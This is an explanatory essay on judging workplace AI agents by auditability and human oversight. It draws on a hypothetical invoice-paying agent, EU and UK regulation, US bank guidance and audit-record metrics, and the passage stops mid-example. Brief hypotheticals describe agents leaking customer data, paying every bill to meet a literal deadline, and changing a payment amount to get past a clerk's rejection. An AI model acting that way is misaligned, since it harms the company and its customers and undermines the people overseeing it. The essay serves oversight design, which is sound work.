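# Choosing AI deployments inside organisations by auditability and human oversight

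## What auditability and human oversight mean for an AI tool at work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or preparing a payment, as well as producing text. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI tool in its own work, and the supplier is the company that provides the tool or the model inside it. Deployers usually compare tools on what they can do and what they cost, but they can also compare them on auditability and human oversight. Auditability is whether the organisation can reconstruct and check what the tool did. Human oversight is whether a person can in practice catch and correct its mistakes. Both matter more for agents than for software that only drafts text, because an agent's mistake may reach a customer or a bank account before anyone has seen it.

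*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a typical failure. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the message disclosed information it should not have, such as another customer's data. The company has to establish what happened, whether it broke the rules, and who or what was responsible.

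The recipient still has the email, but it gives only a partial account of what happened because it does not show which records the agent read or what the employee had asked for. Suppose the company also has a rule that no customer data may leave without an employee's prior approval. If the tool never stored approvals, nobody can say whether the agent broke that rule, however many other events the tool logged. Such a rule is undecidable, meaning that the record lacks a field needed to establish whether the agent followed it. Those who might be responsible include the employee who gave the instruction, the manager who opened the whole customer file to the agent, and the supplier of the outside service.

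### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues use the case to separate three terms. Accountability means that someone can establish whether an action broke a rule and who was responsible. Auditability means that a system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for accountability. Auditing is the work of using that evidence to reconstruct the episode and reach a verdict. The evidence is kept in the audit record, which shows what a tool did, in what context, on whose authority and with what result. The paper sets five conditions for this record, one of which is protection against later tampering. An organisation can commission an audit at any time, but it cannot make a past event auditable if the tool did not store the necessary evidence when the event happened.

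The paper's central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition, because the paper ties accountability to a verdict that an auditor can reach from the record alone. In a real dispute, the company would have other evidence, such as the recipient's copy, the employee's memory and perhaps the mail server's logs. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, without a good record, finding out what happened depends on luck and the goodwill of witnesses, and that claim is still enough for a buyer.

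For many scholars, a verdict is also only part of accountability. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) follows Bovens's model, in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an internal auditor, that can discuss it and impose consequences. On this view, the record has to suit the people who will judge it. If only the supplier's engineers can read a log, the company's data-protection officer has very little to assess.

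### Explainability, monitoring and reviewability

In their review of the literature in *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe that people often confuse auditability with related concepts. They use explainability to mean making a system's technical workings and decisions understandable to humans, and auditability to mean the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, for systematic and independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the model. They add that explanations help with an audit but are not the same thing. Explanations fall short partly because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or the assumptions they made when designing it. Even with a perfect account of why the model picked that recipient's address, the company would still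 not know who gave the agent access to the file, or whether anyone had approved the message.

Technical monitoring, which engineers call observability, comes closer to auditability. It consists of the dashboards and traces that show an operator what running software is doing, but auditors need different facts. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard may list every prompt and the name of every software tool the agent used, yet lack the approvals, the category of data involved and the identity of whoever made the request. They also note that blocking forbidden actions as they occur reduces harm at the time, but any action the blocking software lets through still needs a trace.

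Cobbe and colleagues' term "reviewability" comes from English administrative law. Courts reviewing a public decision mostly examine whether the process was sound, not whether the decision was right, and officials have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to algorithmic systems in any sector. They call for suitable records at every stage: the decision to commission the system, the impact assessment, procurement, development, daily use and any later investigation. Records are commonly incomplete because the people in charge don't think to document the organisational side, which the paper calls "unwitting opacity". Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because readers can miss relevant facts among too many records as easily as when records are missing.

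Verma and colleagues treat reviewability and auditability as one concept, but separating them is more useful to someone choosing a tool, because different parties control the records. The supplier largely determines what the tool can log about each action, while the deployer is responsible for recording why it bought the tool and on what terms. In their review, Verma and colleagues focus more on the developer's side. They group the obstacles to auditing AI as technical, organisational, methodological and regulatory, and among the organisational ones they report that the industry tends to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. A deployer who buys a finished agent is affected by that habit and can do little about it except negotiate or choose another supplier.

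### Human oversight and its usual forms

Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct, override or stop what a tool does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it similarly. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls for at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A job description therefore can't show whether oversight is effective. One of the paper's cautionary examples is the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise British school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades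 than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Oversight of an agent in an accounts office usually takes one of three forms. In the first, called "human in the loop", the agent stops before each payment at an approval step, where it waits for a person to accept or reject the proposed action. In the second, called "human on the loop", a person watches the payments go out and intervenes when something looks wrong. In the third, a person checks a batch of payments afterwards. If the reviewer is ill, payments stop under the first form and continue unwatched under the second. Under the third, they also continue, but errors go unnoticed until the reviewer is back.

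*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that treats approving and watching as different kinds of oversight. When a person is in the loop, the process produces nothing without them. When a person is on the loop, the process runs by itself and they can only prevent, modify or override the result. Checking afterwards counts as on the loop with a delay, and the study expects it to spread because it copes with larger volumes. The harm a delay can cause depends on the action, since a company may recover a mistaken payment but cannot make a stranger forget a customer's medical details. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, since the person can still act before the output takes effect.

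*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied feedback or labels for training the model. A supplier could truthfully use the phrase in a sales brochure in the machine-learning sense and offer no approval step. In 2019, the EU's expert group named in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches among the ways to secure oversight, according to *AI Ethics Guidelines*.

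Even an honest claim of human oversight may not specify where in the process a person reviews the tool's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single step, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that both models of oversight developed around systems with identifiable points at which a person could intervene. Such points are harder to find in an agent that chains dozens of actions together.

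### Either property without the other

An AI tool can be auditable and still have no working human oversight at the moment it acts. For example, an agent might pay invoices overnight and keep a complete, tamper-proof record of everything it does. Each morning the finance team can establish which payments were wrong, under which rule, and on whose authority, but nobody could have stopped the payments as they were made.

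A clerk may approve every payment in a pop-up window and know the suppliers well enough to reject the bad ones, while the tool keeps no record of what the window displayed or who clicked. The oversight may be excellent, but if a wrong payment goes through, the company cannot tell whether the clerk approved it, a colleague did, or the tool paid without approval. This is also bad for the clerk, who is the easiest person to blame. The EDPS warns organisations against using a human in this way to deflect accountability for what the system decided.

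In practice, auditability and human oversight make each other more useful. Reviewers need a record to check a decision afterwards, and a record of how often they overrule the tool is evidence about both the tool and the reviewers. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks EU institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a sample of decision logs, with 10% as its example. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should stay out of use until someone has dealt with the risks. The checklist gives no figure for "frequent", so each deployer has to choose one. A deployer may make that figure, or a minimum standard for the audit record, a required condition. A tool must meet a required condition to be considered, whatever its other merits.

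### Serving the organisation's goals

Alignment with organisational goals here means that a tool's effects serve what the organisation wants, within its rules. This takes more than following a prompt literally. An agent told to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday could do exactly that by paying every document in the queue, including duplicates and disputed bills. Nobody spelled out that the company wanted to pay only what it owed, once, to the right supplier and with the signatures its rules require, because any clerk would have known that.

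AI researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean, roughly, that a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Alignment helps an organisation deploying a model, but it is not enough. Nian and colleagues observe that many agent failures arise from the model's surroundings, such as changed outside services, updated add-ons or human approvals, and that even a perfectly aligned model cannot be audited inside a badly instrumented system.

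Somebody also has to state the goals. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that whether to avoid false alarms or missed cases is a question about values, which nobody can answer without stating those values first. An invoice agent that holds back every doubtful bill will pay some suppliers late, while one that pays promptly will let more mistakes through. Which one serves the company better depends on the company's stated priorities and on what happens in use. Companies usually find out by running a pilot, a limited use of the tool with measurements fixed in advance, before deciding whether to use it more widely.

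### Where the two criteria come from

Oversight has its roots in the three fields already mentioned, and auditability owes most to accountancy. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine those systems directly. An organisation that inspects only the emails and payments its AI agent produces is likewise failing to examine the system itself.

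Banks developed a second tradition for their statistical models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of financial harm from relying on a model's output, and they replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Lack of standing would have been enough for Ofqual's advisory group to fail this test. The guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it, and recommends further analysis before anyone extends a model to a new use. These principles carry over well to agents, but only by analogy, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the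 guidance as too new and fast-changing. It refers banks to their own risk management for such tools.

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, brought the audit tradition to AI development. They proposed that companies building AI have their own staff audit a product before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage leaves documents behind, and the auditors measure the product against the company's declared principles. The proposal's two worked examples, a smile detector for photo booths and a screening tool for child abuse, were hypothetical. Insiders can see training data and intermediate models that an outside auditor usually cannot, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent and seldom see the results. A deployer can also check a tool against its own written rules, though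 it will rarely have access to the training data or intermediate models.

### An invoice case

Suppose a wholesaler is considering an AI agent that reads supplier invoices and proposes payments. Every figure below is an assumption that a real company would have to replace with its own measurements.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Invoices a month | 10,000 |
| Invoices for which the agent proposes a wrong payment | 2%, or 200 a month |
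| Cost of each error that nobody catches | £300 |
| Time for a proper human check | 2 minutes |
| Cost of staff time | £30 an hour |

With no checks, the errors would cost 200 × £300 = £60,000 a month. Checking every invoice properly would take 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, and cost £10,000 a month, which is £1 an invoice. That would save the full £60,000 if reviewers found every mistake, but real reviewers miss some. Their catch rate is the share of errors they detect among those put before them. The wholesaler cannot infer this rate from 10,000 clicks on "approve", but it can measure it by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real invoices and counting how many the reviewers find.

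Some of these assumptions are rough. The £300 is an average. A duplicate payment that a supplier returns after one phone call costs far less, while a transfer to a fraudster's account may cost the whole sum. The two minutes allow for comparing the invoice with the order and the supplier's bank details. A ten-second glance would cost less but wouldn't leave time for that comparison. The table also leaves out the mistakes that the wholesaler's staff make today without an agent, and the cost of holding up good invoices by mistake. The wholesaler can learn the real value of the 2% only by comparing a sample of the agent's proposals with the correct payments, so it needs a record of what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

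## Deciding how strict the requirements must be for each use

A wholesaler could use an invoice tool to summarise each invoice for a clerk, propose a payment that a clerk approves, or release the money without waiting for anyone. If the tool misreads an amount, the clerk may lose a minute in the first case, while the company may lose the payment in the third. The requirements should therefore depend on the use. If a company sets the same requirements for everything it calls AI, they will be too strict for harmless uses or too loose for dangerous ones.

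### Four questions for sorting uses

A company can sort each proposed use by asking:

1. Does the tool recommend, prepare or execute?
2. Can anyone undo the effect of a mistake, and how fast?
3. Whom would a mistake affect?
4. How many actions does the tool take a day?

A tool's role is to recommend if it supplies information or advice and a person does the rest, to prepare if it sets up an action that takes effect once a person accepts it, and to execute if it acts without waiting. The role depends on the tool's permissions. An agent with a login for the bank's payment portal can execute payments even if it is instructed only to propose them. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes five roles. According to the law firm TLT, they start with AI as a plain tool and move through joint planning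 to recommending options. Three roles are enough for setting requirements, because the controls have to change only when a tool can set up an action and again when it can complete one.

British financial firms still seem to use most agents cautiously, to support decisions that people make and carry out themselves. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 105 firms answered the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly for this kind of support. The figures describe only the firms that took part.

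Whether a mistake is reversible depends partly on how quickly someone notices it. A company can probably recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier months later, but it may have only hours to recover a payment from a fraudster. An accounts team that checks its books against the bank statement once a month will usually notice the fraud too late. The company should write down how long it has to reverse each kind of mistake and how long it normally takes to notice one. If noticing takes longer, it should treat the mistake as irreversible.

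The third question is whether a mistake stays inside the accounts office or affects other businesses or private individuals. A supplier with a contract and a finance department can usually protect itself, but a private person may lose income or have personal details disclosed, and data-protection law may then apply.

Volume affects both the cost of checking and the size of the loss. If the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly invoices arrive over 20 working days, it handles 500 a day. At two minutes each, proper checks would take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two clerks can do. The expected loss before anyone notices a problem is:

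actions a day × share that are wrong × cost of each error × days until someone notices

On the assumptions used so far, five working days without checks would cost 500 × 2% × £300 × 5 = £15,000. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, the same five days would cost £150,000.

One workable rule for turning the answers into a level of strictness starts from the first question, with light requirements for a tool that recommends, standard ones for a tool that prepares and strict ones for a tool that executes. The company moves a use up a level if nobody could undo a mistake in time, or if a mistake could seriously harm a private person. It moves a use down a level if staff can undo a mistake within minutes and nobody outside the company would notice it, so an agent that files invoices in folders needs only standard requirements even though it executes. The volume of actions doesn't change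 the level, but it determines the form of oversight, because above a certain number nobody can approve each action properly. Legal duties apply at every level. No study supports these particular steps, and a company can choose others, but it should settle on its rule before anyone has a favourite product.

American bank examiners now work with similar factors. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider whether an action can be reversed, what its impact could be, how autonomous the system is, what permissions it has and how sensitive its data are. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might pose more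 risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The framework has four illustrative tiers but no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

The OCC's factors also include how well a bank can trace the system's outputs. For a buyer, traceability works better as a requirement than as a factor in assigning a risk category. Otherwise a badly logged tool would only be placed in a higher risk category, when it may make more sense to reject it.

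### Required conditions for three versions of the invoice tool

The table applies the rule to the three versions, each handling 500 invoices a day. The conditions are an illustration for the invented wholesaler.

| | Summarises invoices | Proposes payments | Releases payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Recommends | Prepares | Executes |
| Undoing a mistake | Clerk opens the original invoice | Clerk rejects the proposal | Recipient has to return the money |
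| Who bears a mistake | Accounts staff | Company and suppliers, if the clerk misses it | Company and suppliers, at once |
| Level | Light | Standard | Strict |
| Access | Reads invoices only | Cannot pay without a clerk's approval | Pays only known bank details, within fixed limits |
| Audit record | Link to the invoice, date, tool version | Also the original proposal, what the clerk saw, who decided and when | Also the limits in force and every stop, stored where the agent cannot change them |
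| Human review | Clerk's normal work, plus occasional samples | Trained clerk with time and authority to reject | Approval of exceptions, daily sample of the rest |
| Stopping | Switch the tool off | Return to manual entry | Tested stop control, delay before money leaves, manual fallback |

The conditions for summaries are light because clerks are expected to still open the invoices. If clerks begin to pay from the summary alone, a misread amount goes straight into a payment, and the tool has more influence than its label implies. The occasional samples should therefore also measure how often clerks open the original.

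For the proposing version, the clerk is the main barrier between a wrong proposal and a wrong payment. The payment system has to enforce the approval step, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can't guarantee that the agent will wait for approval. The record also needs the time of each decision. At ten seconds an invoice, a month's approvals would take about 28 hours, compared with 333 hours for proper checks. If the time stamps show a total of 28 hours, the clerk is approving invoices without checking them properly, and the wholesaler is in effect running the releasing version.

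The version that releases payments needs limits because losses on the worst day could be far larger than the average error suggests. Suppose the average invoice is £1,500, so that £750,000 passes through the agent daily. An attacker who got it to accept new bank details for a few large suppliers could take far more than £300 a time. If the wholesaler could bear a loss of £40,000, it might cap payments released without an independent check at that amount per day. The cap would cover only about 27 average invoices. Clerks or ordinary software would have to compare each remaining payment with the order and the bank details on file, and the business case for the agent should include that cost.

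### What the EU AI Act requires of a deployer

The EU AI Act's main duties on records and oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone AI systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery forms a separate group. Paying supplier invoices is not an Annex III use, but the wholesaler could still come under these rules if it used AI to rate its clerks' performance from the approval records or to judge whether a private customer should get credit. A company based outside the EU also has to check whether anyone uses the tool's output in the EU.

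Three articles make a good template even for uses outside the high-risk list. Article 12, which concerns the product, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to log. A tool could therefore comply and still leave a company unable to check whether its own rule was followed, for instance because the log has no field for the manager's approval of a changed bank account. The deployer has to derive such fields from its own rules.

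Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The supplier can provide a reject button and a warning about automation bias, but the deployer has to measure whether reviewers then catch errors.

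The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think its normal use presents a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

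Companies tend to underestimate the duty to appoint overseers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams assume an organisational chart is enough evidence. In its view, they need to show who the reviewer is, what that person can decide, when they must intervene, how they escalate problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the wholesaler's accounts office, for example, a named clerk could have the authority to reject any payment, a duty to stop the agent after two wrong bank accounts in a day, and a specific manager to call.

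Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Accounting can require a longer period. If the wholesaler's auditors finish four months after the financial year ends, they may question a payment made almost 16 months earlier, so the company should keep its records at least that long, subject to data-protection limits. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so if the supplier holds the logs, the deployer has to secure access by contract.

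These duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European leasing federation Leaseurope (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain all three articles. The wording of Article 26's opening duties is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces.

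### Automated decisions about people

Data-protection law applies to automated decisions about people, whether or not the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

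A decision is "solely automated" unless a human is meaningfully involved. Under the European data-protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The law may therefore treat a tool's recommendation as a decision, which is a good reason to check how people use the tool's output before answering the first sorting question with "recommend".

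The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK version of these rules. It defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. It permits more such decisions than before if the organisation provides safeguards, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A commercial guide by GLACIS (2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

Most of the wholesaler's invoices come from companies, which these rules do not protect, but the rules do protect sole traders because they are individuals. Paying a sole trader a few days late would probably not count as a significant effect. Marking one as a fraud risk and blocking all further payments might well count, in which case the wholesaler would need a reviewer who looks at the invoices themselves and can lift the block without asking permission. The EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight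 sets a higher standard, since the reviewer's involvement should also improve the decisions.

### What the FCA found in British firms

The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, has no separate rulebook for AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervision and from trials with firms. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA publication covers tools that firms build, buy, receive inside other software or give to staff as decision support. It is meant for financial firms, not wholesalers, but the failures it describes could happen in any accounts office.

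Some firms deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to an account in the National Law Review. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses, which led to gaps in auditability and documentation. Some accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. One good example was a firm whose independent ethics panel reviewed proposed uses before deployment. A small wholesaler does not need a panel, but it could ask a manager outside the accounts department to challenge the sorting.

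Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that manual review can create a false sense of comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain, and that oversight can become a box-ticking exercise. A firm that depends on people to prevent poor outcomes should consider changing the model or how it is deployed, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The EDPS checklist gives similar advice for systems that need frequent intervention. Suppose that 150 of the wholesaler's 200 monthly errors come from one supplier's unusual invoice layout. The company should then fix how the tool reads that layout or exclude that supplier's invoices from the tool, because clerks who have to catch the same mistake 150 times a month will sometimes miss it.

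The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin. The sorting procedure depends on such a list, since a company can't sort uses it doesn't know about. The examples show how firms go wrong, but a regulator selected them, and they don't show how common each fault is.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The regulator is mainly concerned with agents that, beyond giving information, start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Regulated firms must show that they understand a system's autonomy, its risks and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms that break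 existing requirements risk fines, public censure and prosecution, and the FCA can bar individuals from regulated work.

The Paypers reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on. The wholesaler's bank may therefore want to know whether a person or an agent is sending the wholesaler's instructions. A buyer considering the releasing version should ask the bank about this before signing with a supplier.

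### American bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as a letter, SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Both agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the bulletin, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it.

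The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, but an opinion piece in American Banker argues that existing risk-management expectations still applied to banks' use of agents. A Reuters report in October supported this view. Unnamed sources said US regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, whether they could track and audit the agents' decisions, and how they could shut the systems down (carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The agencies declined to comment.

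The OCC's November framework then put similar points in writing. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, they include human approval for consequential decisions, records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions. The framework is a tool for examiners and imposes no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is largely permissive, telling banks what they "may" document or "could" consider, and that the OCC expects to keep revising the framework.

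The OCC's April guidance excludes deterministic rule-based software because it doesn't meet the definition of a model, but the example in the OCC's November framework treats a rule-based agent that can start payments as potentially riskier than an advanced drafting tool. The November approach suits a deployer better because a wrong payment costs the wholesaler the same whether a language model or a simple script released it. An old script with a bank login therefore belongs on the list of uses too.

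### Itemised criteria

The Australian government's technical standard for AI is much more detailed. It has 148 numbered criteria, from defining an operating model to shutting a system down, and marks each as required or recommended. The required criteria include end-to-end auditability, defined mechanisms for human oversight and control, and tests of those controls and of logging. Recording version information in audit logs and reducing staff's over-reliance on AI are only recommended.

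A company can use such a list to find gaps in its own, but it should set the priorities itself. For the releasing agent, the wholesaler would make version information a requirement, because after a faulty update it would have to find every payment the new version made. It could drop many of the criteria on training data and model design, because a buyer of a finished product cannot meet them on its own. It would also have to turn broad criteria into tests that a tool can fail. "Provide end-to-end auditability" could become "For any payment in the last 16 months, an employee who did not handle it can find out within ten minutes who approved it and what they saw."

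### Whether postponed deadlines remove the need

The new EU dates give companies with an Annex III use 16 more months, until late 2027, to meet the AI Act's requirements for records and oversight. These companies may reasonably put off paperwork whose only purpose is to show compliance with the Act. But the National Law Review calls it a mistake to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act still apply from 2 August 2026, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions remain in force.

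More importantly, most of the requirements do not depend on the deadline. The invoice tool is outside the high-risk list, so neither date affects it, but unchecked errors would still cost the wholesaler £60,000 a month on the assumptions above. If a supplier disputes a payment made in March 2027, the company will need a record made at the time. A three-year contract signed in January 2027 would also run about two years past the new date, and a buyer that had treated logs as optional would have to negotiate for them after losing most of its bargaining power. The FCA's examples of firms that added governance too late support the same conclusion, although they come from one sector.

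### Whether strict requirements waste effort

The opposite objection is that strict requirements waste effort on trivial uses, and American banking offers some evidence of this. The 2011 guidance led banks to invest heavily in periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Industry feedback and OCC commentary indicated that the guidance was being applied more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. The industry had an interest in complaining because it bore the cost, but the OCC partly agreed. In 2025 it clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

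Applying the same strict requirements to every use can lose money, as the summarising tool shows. Suppose it misreads 2% of invoices, or 200 a month, and one misreading in 20 leads a clerk to make a wrong payment. The loss would be 10 × £300 = £3,000 a month. Having a second person check every summary for two minutes would cost £10,000 a month. Even if the checker caught every error, the check would pay for itself only if more than one misreading in six led to a wrong payment. For the version that releases payments, where every error becomes a wrong payment, the same £10,000 could prevent up to £60,000 of losses.

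This is an argument for sorting uses, but someone has to maintain the list, and a manager who wants a tool quickly has a reason to describe it as a summariser. The wholesaler can limit the work by asking the four questions about every tool and keeping longer reviews for uses at the standard or strict level. It also has to ask the questions again whenever a tool gains a new permission, affects new people or handles many more cases. If an update gives the summarising tool a login for the payment system, that use becomes strict the same day, even if the tool has not yet made a payment.

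## Testing whether the tool's actions can be reconstructed

Suppose the wholesaler adopts the ten-minute requirement for tracing who approved a payment and what they saw. A supplier may promise "full logging" in good faith and still sell a tool that fails the requirement, because the log may list every payment but omit the approvals. The wholesaler can find out only by trying to reconstruct some real payments. It should do this before buying or, if the supplier offers no trial, at the start of the pilot.

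The test follows the five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for an audit record. Each condition has two measures, so the wholesaler can set minimum levels in advance and score a tool's record against them.

### Five conditions and their measures

The conditions follow from the verdict an auditor must be able to give after an investigation. Each part of that verdict depends on a different condition. For one invoice, a complete verdict might be that the agent paid £1,500 to the account on file on its second attempt, after a clerk had rejected the first; that this complied with the approval rule; that a named clerk approved it in a run started by the accounts manager; and that nobody has altered the record since.

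| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Action coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions | Record fidelity = recoverable required fields ÷ all required fields, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Phase coverage = phases visible in the record ÷ phases that occurred | Gap burden = total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
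| Checkable rules | Did it comply? | Decidable share = rules that the record can settle ÷ all rules | Detection latency = time when the record establishes a violation − time of the violation |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness = relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant actions | Average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Integrity level, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the whole record |

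Action coverage and record fidelity measure different failures. A log that records that each database query happened, but not its content or result, has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity close to 0. "Relevant" actions are those to which a rule could apply, such as payments, emails, file changes, approvals and handovers to another agent. The log does not need to include every internal state of the model.

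Phases matter because a single action can look innocent out of context. For example, one clerk might reject a proposed payment, and a second might accept it after the agent changes the amount. A record of only the successful attempt would show a normal payment, and the auditor could not tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a refusal. The gap burden is needed because a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean one missing step or a thousand. Phase coverage also has a weakness that the paper does not resolve. When a phase is missing from the record, the auditor may not know whether it never happened or nobody recorded it. A tool can reduce this doubt by writing an entry at the start and end of every phase.

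The chain of responsibility runs backwards from the component that carried out the action to the person who started it. For an invoice, the chain might be the payment software, the agent, the approving clerk and the accounts manager. An auditor who can identify the software and the agent but not the clerk has recovered two links. Finding the manager's name elsewhere does not add a third, because the clerk is the link between the agent and the manager.

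Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable when seven of the measures each reach a threshold: the two for actions, the two for phases, the decidable share, attribution completeness and the integrity level. A good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. Detection latency, chain length and verification time only describe how well or how efficiently an audit works once it is possible. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so the wholesaler has to set them based on the consequences of a gap.

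### What one missing field can do

In the customer-email example, one rule was undecidable because the approvals weren't stored. Any rule is undecidable if it needs a field that is missing from all the log entries relevant to it. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they admit that it is "not a deep result". The wholesaler can find such gaps in an afternoon, without running the tool, by comparing its rules with the supplier's list of log fields.

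In this example, the wholesaler is testing the version of the agent that proposes payments for a clerk to approve. Its ten rules together require eight fields for each payment: a link to the invoice, the agent's original proposal, the amount paid, the account paid, what the clerk saw, the time of approval, the approver's identity and the tool version. The log lacks the approver's identity.

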